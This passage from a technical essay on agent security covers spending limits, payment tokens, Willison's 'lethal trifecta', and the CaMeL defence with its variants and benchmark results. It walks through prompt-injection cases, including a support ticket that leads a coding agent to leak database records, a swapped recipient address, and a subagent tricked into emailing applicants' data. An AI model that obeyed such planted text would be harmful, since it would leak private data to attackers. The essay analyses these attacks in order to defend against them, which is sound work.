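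| Ten subagents working in parallel for an hour | Ten hours of working time | One hour of running time |

Docker's treatment of unpriced models is the riskier choice, because a spending limit has no effect on them. Both products can also exceed the limit, since neither interrupts a model request that has already started. In Anthropic's example, a session with a limit of 50 cents pauses at 53. The excess could be larger with ten subagents, because each could have a request in progress when the total crosses the limit.

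Anthropic's total covers model tokens, web searches and the session's running time, but not the load on a company's own database. A query that takes few tokens to write may occupy that database for 30 seconds, so the operator also needs a limit on total query time or the number of calls. LangChain, a library for building agents, includes *toolCallLimitMiddleware*, which counts tool calls during one run or over a whole conversation and can end the run at the limit. If each query takes 30 seconds, a limit of 40 calls allows at most 20 minutes of database time.

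A token budget may be only advisory. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes one in which Claude sees a running countdown of its remaining tokens and tries to finish in time. This helps the agent end with a summary instead of stopping halfway through an action, but Anthropic calls the budget a soft hint that Claude may exceed. Such a budget is a weak security measure because it relies on the model it is supposed to restrain.

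Limits on money, tokens and calls also don't distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones, and a single call can send a payment that nobody can get back. Irreversible actions need their own limit, which for many tasks should be zero unless a person approves. Operators can make some actions reversible, for example by keeping backups in case the agent deletes records, but they can't take back an email.

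Payment tokens are one example of such an allowance. Stripe's *shared payment tokens* describes a token that an agent gives a seller to charge. The token specifies the seller, a maximum amount and an expiry date, so it works much like one of Hardy's capabilities, whereas a card number works at any shop up to the card's limit. AI Engineer (2026), which runs conferences for developers, describes a demonstration in which the token allowed $25 at one test seller for 30 days, although the card behind it had a higher limit. Stripe enforces these terms itself, so an agent that misreads a price or falls for a fake shop can't exceed them, though it can still buy the wrong item from the permitted seller.

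A limit on each purchase doesn't limit total spending, since 40 purchases of $25 come to $1,000. According to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, customers currently have to approve every request, and the company plans to let them set spending limits instead. Approval should work better for purchases than for shell commands, because purchases are less frequent and easier to judge. If agents start buying things all day, customers may stop reading those prompts too.

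### Harm without an escape

In 2025 researchers at General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a support system that used Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. The attacker filed a support ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. A developer then asked Cursor, a coding agent connected to the database through Supabase's MCP server, to list the latest tickets. The agent followed the instructions in the ticket and copied private records from elsewhere in the database into a field the attacker could read.

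An authorised account sent valid SQL and the database ran it correctly, so nothing escaped from a sandbox. The account had far too much access because, as Willison noted, it bypassed the rules that restrict which rows each user can see. A narrower account would have reduced the loss, but it would not have stopped the agent from following the instructions in the ticket. Some agents also need private records to do their job.

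Supabase responded in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported such a leak, but it accepted that the danger was real. Its existing read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing to the ticket, but an agent with another outgoing channel, such as email, could leak the data that way. Supabase had also tried adding warnings to query results and using models to spot dangerous text, which reduced the risk without eliminating it. It now advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data. This is sound advice for building software, but it doesn't help a company that wants an agent to answer questions from live records.

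*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data this way: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker can influence, and it can communicate with the outside world. In the Supabase demonstration, one MCP server provided all three.

Removing any one of the conditions prevents the theft. For instance, the support agent could read tickets without access to the private tables, or read both but have no way to send anything out. The outgoing channel is easy to overlook, because data can leave when the agent loads an image from a web address or shows the user a link to click. However, many useful agents need all three conditions. An email assistant, for example, reads private messages, receives text from strangers and sends replies.

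Willison listed attacks of this kind on 17 products and features, and wrote that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outgoing channel. Users who combine tools from several vendors can't count on such a fix, because each tool may be safe by itself. The three conditions also cover only data theft. An agent that reads hostile text and can delete files is dangerous even if it has no secrets to leak.

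### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is meant to make agents safer when all three conditions hold. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models, as Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). The first model plans the work and never sees untrusted text, while the second reads untrusted text but has no tools. Planted instructions therefore can't add a step to the plan, but they can still corrupt the information the second model extracts.

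CaMeL adds an interpreter that runs the plan and tracks each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a value's tags record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the call and these tags, then allows or denies the call. CaMeL's designers call the tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, the tags are only labels that policies read.

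Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address, but an attacker has added text to the notes.

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. The interpreter reads the notes and tags their contents as untrusted.
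3. The second model extracts the two values. The planted text persuades it to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The interpreter tags both values as coming from the notes.
4. The interpreter fetches the document, whose tags list the people who may read it.
5. Before sending, the policy looks for the address on that list. The attacker's address isn't there, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

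The outcome depends on what the planted text tries to change.

| The planted text tries to | Two models without tracking | CaMeL with this policy |
|---|---|---|
| Add a step that forwards the user's inbox | Fails, because the plan is already fixed | Fails for the same reason |
| Replace Bob's address | The attacker gets the document | The interpreter blocks the message or asks the user |
| Name a different document that Bob may read | Bob gets the wrong document | Bob gets the wrong document |

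CaMeL can control where data goes, but it can't tell whether the data is correct.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with attacks planted in the data. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they compared its published figures with their own tests of other defences. *Kairos* (2026) contains a separate test with CaMeL's policies switched on. The table also includes the harder AgentDyn tasks.

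| Test | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without a defence | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 83.0% | 53.6% | 57.7% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, *Kairos* | 87.0% | 40.4% | 28.3% | 0.4% |
| AgentDyn, Li and colleagues | 53.3% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |

The completion rates are for tasks with no attack under way. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison includes attacks, CaMeL completes 54.5% of the users' tasks and the undefended agent 50.0%, because attacks also distract an undefended agent from its work. In Debenedetti and colleagues' own measurements, CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. In another test, reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The models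 and settings differ between these tests, so the spread from 30% to 54% doesn't show that CaMeL has become worse.

The near-perfect security scores are weaker evidence than they look. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested a simple filter, a model that removes suspicious text from tool results. It also stopped every attack on AgentDojo, and the agent using it completed 74% of the tasks. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. CaMeL's design is a better argument for it. An attacker may eventually find wording that the filter misses, but CaMeL's planning model writes the plan without seeing the attacker's text, so no wording can add a step to it.

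That fixed plan is also why CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Li and colleagues built every task so that the agent must change its plan after seeing something new, such as a request to log in before paying. By their count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. Real work presumably falls between the two benchmarks. The researchers told agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the test doesn't show how CaMeL would perform with a person's help.

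### Who writes the policies

The quality of CaMeL's policies depends on the people who write them. Its designers acknowledge that users have to specify the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, finds this worrying because he has trouble thinking through such rules himself. Overly strict policies also bring back approval fatigue.

Several 2026 projects use a model to draft the rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl and Maisel, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's prompts, its tool descriptions and written company policies into formal rules. One model drafts the rules, another criticises them, and software outside the agent enforces them. On a benchmark of medical tasks, the resulting rules covered much more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones.

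In *ActGov* (2026), a model also proposes rules, but the system deploys them only after a formal check that they preserve certain fixed guarantees. One such guarantee is that untrusted content can never cause an outgoing network request. The check can't prove that the operator chose the right guarantees. The model's sources also need care, because tool descriptions often come from whoever wrote the MCP server, and a hostile author might use one to influence the rules.

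CaMeL checks one call at a time, so it can't easily express rules about the order of events, such as a company's rule that an agent needs approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT turns the whole plan into a formal model and checks it before any tool runs. If the approval step is missing, the checker produces an example of the failure and the planning model tries again. Checking the plan first keeps the agent from spending an hour on an investigation that ends with a forbidden step. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

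### When the plan depends on untrusted text

Plans often need to branch on what the agent finds, and a branch can leak information. Suppose a plan sends one standard message if a private file mentions a merger and another if it doesn't. Neither message contains anything from the file, so the tags on both look harmless, but the recipient learns whether the file mentions a merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that tags which follow only the data are not enough for some plans. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close this gap by also tagging whatever depends on a branch.

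An attacker may also be able to choose which branch of the plan the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model has to prepare for whatever might appear, so its plans average about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But if the plan includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, an advertisement can imitate one and get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. A policy can't easily prevent this, because a click at a given position on the screen could do anything.

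Subagents create another gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without policies on data. The main agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The main agent included the summary in its request, and the notification agent treated the whole request as trusted. The notification agent's planning model then added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker, making the notification agent a confused deputy.

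The repair keeps instructions and untrusted data in separate channels when one agent calls another. On the researchers' benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL before the repair, and none after it. The measured gain from the repair is small, but it closes a route that a determined attacker could use every time. The repair also reduces the number of completed tasks, though less with stronger models.

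*Kaer* (2026) lets an agent change its plan without showing the planning model any untrusted text. The agent starts with a minimal plan and revises it only when a step fails. The failure report has to come from a list that the developers wrote in advance, which might include "login required" or "file not found". A hostile web page could cause a false report, but it couldn't add its own instructions.

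A fixed list can't help when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. If someone asks an agent to do whatever their accountant's latest email says, the email has to determine the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of designs that separate planning from reading. The user can approve the steps after the agent reads the email, or the operator can limit the task to tools whose worst possible use is tolerable. For example, an agent that can draft payments but not send them could prepare the payments the accountant asked for and leave the user to send them.
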